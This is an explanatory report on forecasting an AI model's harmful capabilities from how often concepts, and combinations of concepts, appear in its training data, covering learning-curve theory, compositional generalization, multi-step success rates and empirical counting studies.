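# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from training-data frequency and from combinations of concepts

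## The forecasting question and its terms

AI safety researchers use "capability forecasting" to mean judging what an AI model will be able to do before anyone has seen it do it. The judgment matters most for harmful outputs, such as help with building a weapon, an abusive image or a working attack on a computer system. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue development or deployment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Before training, there is no model to test. After training, testers can try only a tiny part of what users might ask for, and a failed attempt may mean only that the tester asked badly. Forecasters therefore need other evidence as well, and the training data are the natural place to look for it.

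It is unsettled how much a model's training data indicate about its abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relationships between the contents of training data and the abilities that emerge from them are not yet fully understood.

The forecasting question is whether the model could produce the output if a skilled tester made a serious effort to bring out its best performance, an effort researchers call *elicitation*. Whether the model would produce it for an ordinary user is a separate question, which the data affect in less obvious ways. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a small example in which Qwen3-14B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained further on ordinary instructions with no safety-related content. This training raised its rate of unsafe responses from 40.75% to 44.85%, although a search of the instructions for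 harmful examples would have found nothing. The paper's method, which estimates the rate before training, correctly predicted an increase but overestimated its size, predicting a rate of 52.10%.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when the developer has it predict the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of them and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the errors. *Post-training*, which is usually much smaller, then turns this predictor into a model that follows instructions, declines some requests and, increasingly, works through problems step by step. *Data filtering* means removing selected material before the model trains on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls interventions on pretraining data potentially powerful, but warns that experiments with them are expensive, error-prone and slow to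 give feedback. A developer can't train a large model ten times to find out which deletions matter, so it has to forecast this when choosing what to filter.

### Two views of where an ability comes from

According to the *frequency view*, the best way to forecast whether a model can produce some content is to count how often that content occurs in its training data. In its strongest form, the argument is that training rewards a model only for predicting its data, so absent content gives the model nothing to learn from and rare content gives it little. When a model appears to do something new, a search of its enormous dataset will often turn up an example. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) come close to this position for image models in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, attributing much of the models' apparent skill with new concepts to the presence of those concepts in the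 training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) express the general idea in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, writing that "model capabilities directly distill their training corpora." The view is also attractive in practice because a developer can count things in a dataset before spending anything on training.

The *composition view* holds that the best forecast comes from the parts a model has learned and how well it combines them. Its strongest form starts from the observation that useful outputs are rarely copies. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, or draw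 a teddy bear riding a skateboard in Times Square. On this view, a model stores reusable parts because it could not store every combination of them, so the absence of a harmful combination from the training data is weak evidence of safety if its parts are common there.

Few researchers hold either view in pure form. Griffiths and colleagues, who make one of the strongest cases for composition, also list where it fails: attaching the right property to the right object, combining many attributes at once, and handling statistically rare combinations. On the other side, Rathi and Radford report that GPT-2 learned basic French from a collection of English documents, some of which contained bits of French, such as a quoted saying. A count of French documents would have been near zero even though the collection contained an appreciable number of French words. The example is a problem for a crude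 frequency forecast, but it also shows how much a forecast depends on what the forecaster counts.

### Counting a cow in a bathrobe

We can define the terms precisely with a harmless example. Suppose we want to predict whether an image generator could draw a cow wearing a bathrobe, and its training data contain 100 million captioned pictures (the numbers here are invented).

A *concept* is any thing, property or skill that can be marked as present or absent in a training example. Suppose a dataset of 100 million pictures has cows in 300,000 and bathrobes in 20,000. Those numbers are the concepts' *counts*, and their *shares* of the dataset are 0.3% and 0.02%. A model's *exposure* to a concept is the count multiplied by the number of times training runs through the dataset, so four passes give an exposure to cows of 1.2 million. Within one fixed dataset, count and share rank concepts in the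 same order, so researchers often use "frequency" for either. But adding 100 million pictures of buildings would halve the share of cows and leave their count unchanged.

Cow and bathrobe are *components* of the requested picture. They form an *unseen combination* if each occurs somewhere in the data but the two never occur together. Writing f for the number of training examples that contain something, the condition is

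f(cow) > 0, f(bathrobe) > 0, and f(cow and bathrobe) = 0.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and adds that the combination must be plausible, which its real photographs guaranteed. If cows and bathrobes appeared in pictures independently of each other, about 60 of the 100 million pictures would contain both (100 million × 0.003 × 0.0002). A count of zero would then mean that cows and bathrobes rarely occur together, not that either is scarce in the data.

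Counts of concept combinations in training data can be too high or too low. Udandarao and colleagues extract "man" and "hat" from the caption "A man is wearing a hat," but not the fact that the man is wearing the hat. By that method, a caption about a farmer in a bathrobe standing beside a cow would count as an example of a cow in a bathrobe, even if no cow in the data wears anything. Counts can also be too low because captions leave things out. Wiedemer and colleagues record a concept only when it appears in the caption and an image-tagging program also finds it in the picture, so a picture of a cow in a robe would not count as a combination if its caption mentioned only the cow.

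*Coverage* is the fraction of possible combinations that the training data contain. For example, 100 animals and 50 garments make 5,000 pairs, so if 600 of them occur in the data, coverage is 12%. *Reach* is the set of outputs the model can produce by combining what it has learned, whether or not they occur in its data. A generator that can put any of the animals in any of the garments has all 5,000 pairs in its reach, including the 4,400 missing from its training data. Adding a choice of 200 settings raises the number of combinations to a million, of which even a very large dataset will contain only a small fraction. Researchers call success on the unseen combinations *compositional generalization*.

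Both views can now be used to make predictions about the same requests. The table gives the strict version of each, in which predictions depend on how often the whole requested output appears in the training data (the frequency view) or only on the parts and the skill of joining them (the composition view).

| | Combination seen in training | Combination unseen in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Components common** | A dog in a sweater. Frequency view: success, provided the pair itself is common. Composition view: success. | A cow in a bathrobe. Frequency view: failure or poor results, because the whole has a count of zero. Composition view: probable success, because the model has learned both parts well. |
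| **Components rare** | A pangolin in a ruff, present in three pictures. Frequency view: weak results, perhaps a near copy of one of the three. Composition view: weak results, because the model has barely learned either part. | A numbat in a cummerbund. Frequency view: failure. Composition view: failure, or success only by luck. |

A pair can never have a higher count than its rarer member, so combinations of rare components are always rare, and the views differ little on the bottom row. They disagree most about unseen combinations of common components. Much harmful content is of this kind, because its components are harmless or useful by themselves, while the whole is illegal, secret or not something people publish. Data filtering adds to this class when it removes every example of a harmful combination but leaves its common components in the data. On the frequency view, this solves the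 problem, but on the composition view it may change very little, and the developer would have to filter out the components too, losing whatever legitimate uses depend on them.

Some evidence suggests that both strict versions are too simple. Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions, on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data. The models did well, which counts of the combinations would not have predicted. But their performance could be predicted from how often each object appeared in the training data, and was limited by the rarest one. This result covers tangible objects in retrieval tasks, and the researchers expect that attaching attributes to the right one of several objects may be harder to predict. The cow in the bathrobe involves a little of that difficulty, because the robe has to be on the cow.

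### Four kinds of harmful output

"Harmful output" covers outputs that depend on their parts in very different ways, and a forecasting method that works for one may fail for another.

The frequency view is strongest for specific facts, such as a particular measurement or the name of a supplier. The parts of an arbitrary fact don't determine it, so a model can't reconstruct a measurement missing from its training data unless that measurement follows by calculation or reasoning from what the model did learn.

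A multi-step procedure is a mixed case. Each step may appear in ordinary textbooks, which makes it easier for a model to combine them, but the model still has to choose the steps, order them and carry conditions from one to the next, and errors accumulate. A model that independently gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time gets the whole procedure right only about 35% of the time. Procedures also tend to contain specific facts, which may be scarce in the training data.

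A harmful image can combine two concepts in the same way as an image of a cow in a bathrobe. Both concepts may be common and harmless on their own. Such images are the clearest test of composition because they have few components and are easy to recognize.

The last kind is a new artifact, such as an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Nobody has written it down, so its count in the training data is zero. A frequency forecast must instead count related text, such as descriptions of similar flaws, and someone must decide how similar the flaws need to be. The skills needed to create the attack are largely ordinary programming skills. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding to illustrate the resulting dilemma: strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work but can be misused in cyberattacks, so a developer who limits it gives up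 much of what customers pay for.

The evidence is still tentative, but according to the same update, removing harmful knowledge from pretraining data may do more to prevent complex harms, such as assistance with weapon development, than to eliminate simple ones, such as offensive text. The 2026 edition likewise reports that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. A plausible reason is that specialized technical knowledge appears in recognizable documents that a filter can find, while insults consist of everyday words and attitudes spread throughout the corpus. If so, the effect of filtering depends more on how common an output's components are in the data than on how complex the output is.

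### An older argument about systematic minds

The disagreement is much older than language models. In 1988, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized the neural-network theories of mind that were then becoming popular. They argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts is tied to the ability to think certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John." Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language by memorizing an enormous phrase book. Someone with a phrase book can learn any entry without learning the rest, and so could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

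They explained this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that related thoughts share them. A mind that builds "John loves the girl" out of *John*, *loves* and *the girl* already has the parts it needs for "the girl loves John". A neural network of the kind they discussed could contain a unit for one thought and lack a unit for the other, so the theory allowed for what they called punctate minds, whose abilities are unrelated to one another. They granted that someone could build a network that happened to be systematic, but objected that the theory didn't explain why minds always are.

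The philosopher David Hume explained thinking mostly by association, in which ideas become linked because they occur together in experience. To account for the idea of a unicorn, he also needed a faculty of imagination, which combines the idea of a horse with the idea of a horn. In a footnote to their paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that they thought this was cheating, since association alone only tracks regularities in what a mind has met. The frequency view is roughly Hume's account without the imagination. Fodor and Pylyshyn also exempted vocabulary from their claim, because a person can learn the word "cat" without ever learning "deciduous conifer." Specific facts are like vocabulary in this respect, which is consistent with their being the frequency view's best case.

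Early experiments seemed to support the critics. According to the summary in *CompoST* (2025), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found in the SCAN tests that recurrent networks succeeded only on sequences very similar to those in training. Lake has since coauthored the paper by Griffiths and colleagues, which takes a more favorable view of current systems. It still finds a gap between networks and people but calls it smaller than ever, and it points out that people are not perfectly systematic either. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), however, argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reexamined a small network that Lake and Baroni had trained specifically to combine rules. They found that it struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range and behaved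 unsystematically even on many problems within that range.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that the 1988 dispute was about how to explain systematic behavior, not whether a network can show it. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table that lists all four behaves perfectly, but nothing about a list explains why it is complete. A harmful output does the same damage whatever produced it, but the distinction matters to a safety evaluator who has tested some combinations and must judge the rest. Success on three of the four sentences is good evidence about the fourth if the model builds them from shared parts. If it works from a list, the evaluator has to find out whether the fourth was in the training data.

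## Mathematical models of learning by repetition and by combination

The simplest mathematical model of learning from data is a lookup table. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyzes a learner of this kind, which stores each training item with its correct answer. It answers correctly when an item is repeated and makes an error when an item is new. This is the purest form of the frequency view, because the learner can't combine anything it has stored.

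### Seeing an item once

Suppose that each training example has the same small chance p of containing a particular item. One example lacks the item with probability 1 − p, and n independent examples all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the learner has seen the item at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an item has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any given example, its expected count after a billion examples is one. The chance of having seen it at least once is only about 63%, because a random dataset of that size may contain it several times or not at all. That chance is about 10% after 100 million examples and over 99.99% after ten billion.

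Real data contain items of very different frequencies. The learner errs on the next example if that example contains item i, which has probability p_i, and none of the previous n examples did. Adding this up over all items gives the expected error rate:

E(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

If the data consist of m equally common items, the error after n examples is roughly e^(−n/m), so it falls to about one in 22,000 once there are ten times as many examples as items.

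Text has a long tail of rare items instead. The most frequent word in a typical English text occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, and in a book that Hutter used as a test, more than half of the different words appeared only once. To model such a tail, let p_i be proportional to i^−(1+α), where i is the item's rank and a smaller α means a heavier tail. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with p_i above 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/(1+α)) most common ones. Its error is the combined probability of all the rest. The tail beyond rank i adds up to something proportional to i^(−α), so the error is proportional to

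n^(−α/(1+α)).

This is a *power law*, meaning that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor. Halving the error takes four times as much data when α = 1 (an exponent of 1/2) and 2,048 times as much when α = 0.1 (an exponent of 1/11). Progress slows down because the remaining errors are all on rare items. For the same reason, a learner's average error is a poor guide to whether it has seen any particular rare item.

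Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but argues that it captures a true reason for the observed power laws. The model does not account for generalization, whereas real networks often answer correctly about things absent from their training data.

### Skills in order of usefulness

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep the long tail but replace the items with skills. They suppose that a network learns indivisible units, or *quanta*, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm, each of which it either has or lacks. They also assume that the network acquires the most useful units first, and that the frequencies with which the units are useful follow a power law.

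Let p_k be the fraction of training examples on which the kth most useful skill helps, and suppose that the network needs τ such examples to learn any skill. Skill k helps on about D × p_k examples in a dataset of D, so the network learns every skill with p_k of at least τ/D. If τ were 1,000, a skill that helps on one example in a million would need a billion training examples, and one that helps on one in ten million would need ten billion. The remaining loss (the error that training tries to reduce) falls with the same exponent as in Hutter's model, α/(1+α). Model size also matters, because each skill uses some of the network's capacity and a small network runs out before it learns the rare ones. Experiments with small models have found thresholds of this kind for rare knowledge, which depend on the model's capacity.

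Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks appeared much more often than others, and networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each task rather suddenly, while the average error declined smoothly, so the model can explain how an ability appears abruptly even when overall loss is predictable.

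The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of small open models, predictions of most words improved at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions draw on several skills, but acknowledge that learning may be gradual. They also grouped 10,000 predictions by whether they depended on similar changes to the model's weights. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. On a logarithmic plot of group size against rank, the slope was about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

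If the quantization model is right, a forecaster can predict a future ability by estimating how often that ability would help predict the training text, rather than by counting mentions of a topic. For example, a network could learn to add from sums scattered across invoices and homework, and then work out 2,534 + 7,261 even if that sum never appeared in the training text.

Power-law learning curves alone don't confirm either model. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small networks similar to language models to predict random walks around a web of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The learning curves followed power laws even though nothing in the data did. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast loss falls with more text without counting skills.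 They used only how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next word. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. Forecasters who want to use the quantization model need evidence about individual skills, because rival explanations also fit the overall curve.

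### More combinations than examples

A set of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Suppose a dataset has 100 million examples, each containing five of the concepts. Each example then includes ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and one set of five. The table shows the highest coverage this dataset could have if its examples repeated combinations as little as possible.

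| Concepts combined | Possible combinations | Most the dataset could contain | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 499,500 | 100% |
| 3 | 166 million | 166 million | 100% |
| 4 | 41 billion | 500 million | 1.2% |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 100 million | 0.001% |

Real coverage would be much lower, because the same common concepts repeatedly appear together. A model that handles most sets of four concepts must therefore be doing something other than recalling them.

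### The skill graph

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical argument for how this could happen. The argument starts from *scaling laws*, the measured relationships between a model's loss, its size and the amount of its training data. It does not describe what happens inside a network.

Arora and Goyal describe a graph with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. A line joins each text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. In their example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence." Working out who "they" refers to requires some grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and knowledge of how councils and demonstrations work. Arora and Goyal assume that every text requires k skills, drawn at random from the full set.

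Each text comes with multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?" A model's competence on a skill is the fraction of texts requiring that skill for which it answers the questions correctly. Its competence on a pair of skills is the same fraction for texts that require both.

Some of a model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. To connect their argument to scaling laws, Arora and Goyal further assume that the rest, the *excess loss*, closely tracks the model's error rate on the questions. Under the scaling law they use, making both the model and its dataset ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss.

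A model that fails on 10% of texts might still fail on nearly every text requiring certain skills. The central theorem limits how many skills can be affected this way. Each text mixes several random skills, so a small set of failed texts can't include most of the texts for many different skills. A low overall error rate therefore guarantees reasonable competence on most skills, however the errors are distributed.

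Arora and Goyal extend the result from single skills to pairs of skills by joining the texts two at a time. A joined text counts as a failure if the model fails on either half, so joining at most doubles the failure rate. A tenfold scale-up halves the failure rate on single texts, so the larger model fails on joined texts at most as often as the smaller model failed on single texts. Each joined text requires 2k random skills, which we can treat as k random pairs, so the theorem applies to pairs just as it did to single skills. After the scale-up, it guarantees the same competence on pairs that it guaranteed on single skills before.

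Another tenfold scale-up extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third scale-up extends it to sets of eight. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a dataset that grows from 10 billion to 10 trillion words or pieces of words. The final model would be proficient in most sets of eight skills. They count about 10^32 such sets, far more than any training data could contain. Training computation grows with the product of model size and data, so each tenfold scale-up of both multiplies the computation by about 100.

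For harmful outputs, the least plausible assumption is that skills mix at random, because secrecy and data filtering can keep the components of a harmful output apart. The guarantee also covers only most combinations, so a model could be competent on 95% of pairs and fail on the one an evaluator is worried about. Finally, answering questions about a text is easier than writing one, which is why Arora and Goyal later helped develop Skill-Mix, a test in which models write text combining several chosen skills.

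Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, replace the random-mixing argument with one about chains of skills. They assume that a model can combine two skills once those skills appear together often enough in its training data. They also assume that if it can combine A with B and B with C, it can combine A with C. For example, an image generator trained on enough pictures of cows in hats, and of hats with bathrobes, could then draw a cow in a bathrobe.

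If such links fall at random among 1,000 skills, one large connected group appears once the average passes one link per skill, or about 500 linked pairs out of 499,500. Below that, the skills form small separate groups. At an average of two links per skill, the large group contains about 80% of the skills, so direct experience of 0.2% of the pairs would put more than 60% of all pairs within reach. The chain assumption is a strong one, and Nayak and Varshney assert it rather than derive it. If it holds even roughly, filtering out the examples that join two skills removes their direct link but leaves the indirect routes between them.

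### Multiplying success rates

An evaluator often knows how well a model performs each component of a task and wants to estimate its performance on the whole. If the task succeeds only when every component does, and the components succeed or fail independently at rates r1, r2 and so on up to rm, the success rate of the whole is their product:

r1 × r2 × … × rm.

If the success rates of the steps multiply, raising each step of a ten-step procedure from 90% to 99% raises the overall success rate from about 35% to 90%, so a modest improvement in the components can look like a new ability appearing suddenly. Okawa and Lubana (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed such jumps in image generators they trained on artificial data. One weak step is enough to keep the overall rate low, since nine steps at 99% and one at 5% give a success rate below 5%.

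When errors are correlated, the components' success rates give only a range for the success rate of the whole. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that the whole can't succeed more often than its weakest component, and that its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the components' failure rates. For ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the range is 0% to 90%. The rate is 90% if all ten steps fail on the same cases, and 0% if each step fails on a different tenth of the cases.

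Measurements suggest that the difference can be large. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 language models prompts with up to 12 simultaneous constraints. With eight constraints, a model that satisfied each one about 41% of the time satisfied all eight 5.7% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.08%, some 70 times lower. An evaluator who multiplied the component rates in a case like this would greatly underestimate what the model could do.

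Components can also interfere with each other, which makes the product too high if the evaluator measured each one alone. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed an uppercase instruction and a lowercase instruction 97% of the time each. The product rule predicts that it would follow both 94% of the time, but no text can be entirely uppercase and entirely lowercase. Milder interference is common, and Vasileva found that success on each constraint declined gradually as the number of constraints grew.

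Multi-step procedures have a similar problem, because each step receives whatever the previous steps produced. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes that a success rate averaged over standalone inputs may not hold for those inputs. The exact probability that the whole procedure succeeds is the product of each step's success rate given that all the earlier steps succeeded. To measure those rates, an evaluator has to test the steps in sequence, using the model's own intermediate results as inputs.

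### Trying again

Users can make more than one attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)^n,

which is Hutter's formula with attempts in place of training examples. At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 500 give more than 99%. The procedure that works 35% of the time reaches 88% in five attempts. A low score on single attempts is therefore weak evidence that an output is beyond a model's reach.

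But attempts at the same problem often fail for the same reason. For example, a model might have a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 problems on a test and no chance of solving the other 50. Its average success rate is 1%, and putting that average into the formula predicts that it will solve more than 99% of the problems in 500 attempts at each. It will actually solve about half. The correct calculation, given in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), applies the formula to each problem separately and then averages the results.

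Researchers have observed the slower growth that this implies. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems solved usually followed a modified power law as attempts increased. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traced this pattern to the many problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeds. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguished these from problems that no number of attempts will solve. An evaluator needs to know which kind of problem a dangerous task is, and a few hundred failed attempts may not be enough to tell.

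Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognize a success. Aksu shows that an independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by the ratio between the check's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a check accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The odds rise ninefold, from 1:99 to 1:11, but about 92% of accepted answers are still wrong. If the check accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, about 90% of accepted answers are correct. A majority vote can't replace such a check, because when there are two possible answers and the model is right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

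Some harmful outputs are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether an image shows what they asked for, and an attacker can run code to see whether it works. Checking a laboratory procedure may take materials, skill and weeks of work, so a hundred candidate procedures are much less useful to an attacker than a hundred candidate programs.

### Choosing what to count

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, bring repetition and combination together in one formula. They generated artificial data from a grammar in which a label expands into several symbols, each of those expands into several more, and so on. Some of the expansion rules are common and others rare. The number of examples a network needs to learn a rule is inversely proportional to the rule's frequency, much as in the quantization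 model. To classify an example, the network has to know the rule behind every one of its parts. If F is the combined frequency of the rules it has learned and each example has m parts, its success rate is

F^m.

If F is 99% and each example has eight parts, the network gets about 92% of examples right, including many whose exact arrangement it has never seen. The learning curves of real networks trained on these data closely matched the formula.

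The results were different for predicting the next symbol, which is closer to what language models do. In that task, the grammar's layered structure determined how fast the loss fell, and rule frequencies didn't change that rate. Even so, Cagnetta and colleagues concluded that rare rules take more data to learn and that a network can't deduce them from common ones.

Rare components also limit learning in the theories of combination. In Arora and Goyal's theory, models tend to learn sets of skills sooner when the sets include more frequent skills. Okawa and Lubana found that their image generators needed considerably more training to combine rarer concepts. Both fit the finding by Wiedemer and colleagues that the rarest object limited CLIP's performance on unseen combinations. Frequency matters whether models learn by repetition or by combination, so the dispute is largely about whether to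 count examples of the whole task or of its components.

The forecast for the cow in a bathrobe reverses depending on the level at which the forecaster counts. The whole picture has a count of zero, so under Hutter's formula a learner has no chance of learning it from any amount of similar data. But bathrobes appear in 20,000 of the 100 million pictures, so a learner is almost certain to see one in the first 50,000. The number of pictures of any animal wearing any garment also matters, because they could teach a generator how clothes fit on animals, a skill that counting only cows and bathrobes leaves out. An arbitrary fact has no useful lower level, so the forecaster has to count the fact itself.

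## Studies that count how often a concept appears in training data

Since 2022, several research groups have counted how often the concepts in a test appear in the training data of real models, and compared the counts with the models' scores. These studies are the main empirical support for the frequency view.

### How researchers count

Text can refer to the same person in many ways, so counting facts takes more than a word search. In *entity linking*, a program matches each mention of a person, place or thing to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same man. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question of which city Dante was born in, the researchers counted the documents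 that mention both Dante and Florence. This count includes documents about Dante's exile from Florence, which may not give his birthplace. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help.

Udandarao and colleagues, like Wiedemer and colleagues, counted a picture-caption pair only when a caption search and an image-tagging program both found the concept. Requiring both matters because many captions on the web describe something other than the picture. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had no concept in common. The caption search looks up the words of a longer name separately, so "a kingbird on a tropical beach" would count as a mention of the tropical kingbird, a species of bird. The tagger must then distinguish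 that species from its relatives, but it is itself a trained model and may be worst at recognizing rare things.

A third method searches for *n-grams*, which are exact sequences of n *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Researchers first build an index of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it, so that a computer can find any phrase without rereading the whole collection. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) indexed about six trillion tokens this way. The index filled 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. Any phrase the search finds is certain to be in the data, but the search misses paraphrases and translations.

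Researchers cannot count a skill like multiplication directly by searching training data, so they have to count something that tends to accompany it, such as the numbers in the problems.

### Facts that few documents mention

Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts with the accuracy of several families of language models on two standard sets of factual questions. The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had about ten relevant training documents, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters.

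The 25% should worry a developer who hopes that a model won't learn dangerous information if it is rare in the training data. Some of those answers may be guesses, since a model that knows only that Dante was a medieval Tuscan poet could well say Florence. But a filter could easily miss ten documents in a large training set.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by giving people a relevant passage and asking them the same kind of question. People did best on the rarest facts. The researchers also tried counting documents by a single entity, so for a question linking Dante and Florence, they counted all the documents that mention Dante, or all those that mention Florence. These simpler counts no longer predicted the models' accuracy when the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. This supports the idea that, for an arbitrary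 fact, a forecaster has to count how often the fact itself appears.

To test whether the documents cause the accuracy, they then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They deleted all the relevant documents for 100 trivia questions from each range of counts (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model did poorly on those anyway.

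This deletion experiment is the best causal evidence in the counting literature, but it removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Comparing the two models on questions whose documents stayed in the data would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from that general decline. The deletion also reduced the counts for the affected questions to zero, so the experiment is good evidence that the documents matter but doesn't show how much accuracy would improve with ten times as many.

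Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM family and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. Letting the model look things up required far fewer resources. When the researchers gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts. An ordinary search program that supplied three passages also improved accuracy however many relevant training documents there were. It helped especially with rare facts, although it was slightly worse at finding passages for them. The number of relevant training documents is therefore a poor guide to which facts a model with a search engine can supply.

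### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

A person who knows how to multiply can multiply any two numbers, however rarely they come up. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked whether the same was true of GPT-J-6B, an open language model. Its training data, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, are public. The problems multiplied a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50. The researchers counted how often each first number occurs anywhere in the Pile and calculated a *performance gap*:

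Δ = accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least common 10%.

With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the multiplications right overall. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on problems with the most common numbers than on those with the least common, so it must have solved at least 78% of the first group and at most 22% of the second. Even the "rare" numbers in this test occurred millions of times in the Pile.

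Easier tasks had smaller gaps. The model got 88% of addition problems right, with a gap of 17 points. When converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end, it reached 100% after 16 examples and the gap disappeared. The model may have learned a general method for this conversion and only fragments of one for multiplication. But the gap has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so a perfect score can also mean that the problems were too easy to expose a weakness.

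Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the gap. Common numbers may be easier to multiply by, since many of them are round, such as 10, 20 and 50. The counts also include dates, prices and page numbers, which don't help a model learn multiplication. A closer substitute for counting worked problems is to count how often the first number and the correct answer occur within five words of each other. With that count, the gap rose to 90 points. A model that had partly memorized its multiplication tables would be expected to show this pattern, but easy products are probably also common in text.

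### A log-linear rule for pictures

Udandarao and colleagues studied tests that researchers call "zero-shot" because the models have had no specific training for them. They counted 4,029 concepts from 27 tests in five datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models: ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. Performance rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the count:

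performance = a + b × log₁₀(f).

Here f is the concept's count, while a and b depend on the model and the test. If a is 0 and b is 10 percentage points, a model trained on the invented dataset with 20,000 bathrobes and 300,000 cows would recognize bathrobes 43% of the time and cows 55%. Raising accuracy on bathrobes to the level of cows would take 280,000 more pictures. Raising accuracy on cows by another 12 points would take 4.2 million more, because each gain of that size requires 15 times as many examples.

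The formula can describe only a middle range of counts. With these values, it would exceed 100% at a large enough count, and it is undefined when f is zero, as f is for the whole picture of a cow in a bathrobe.

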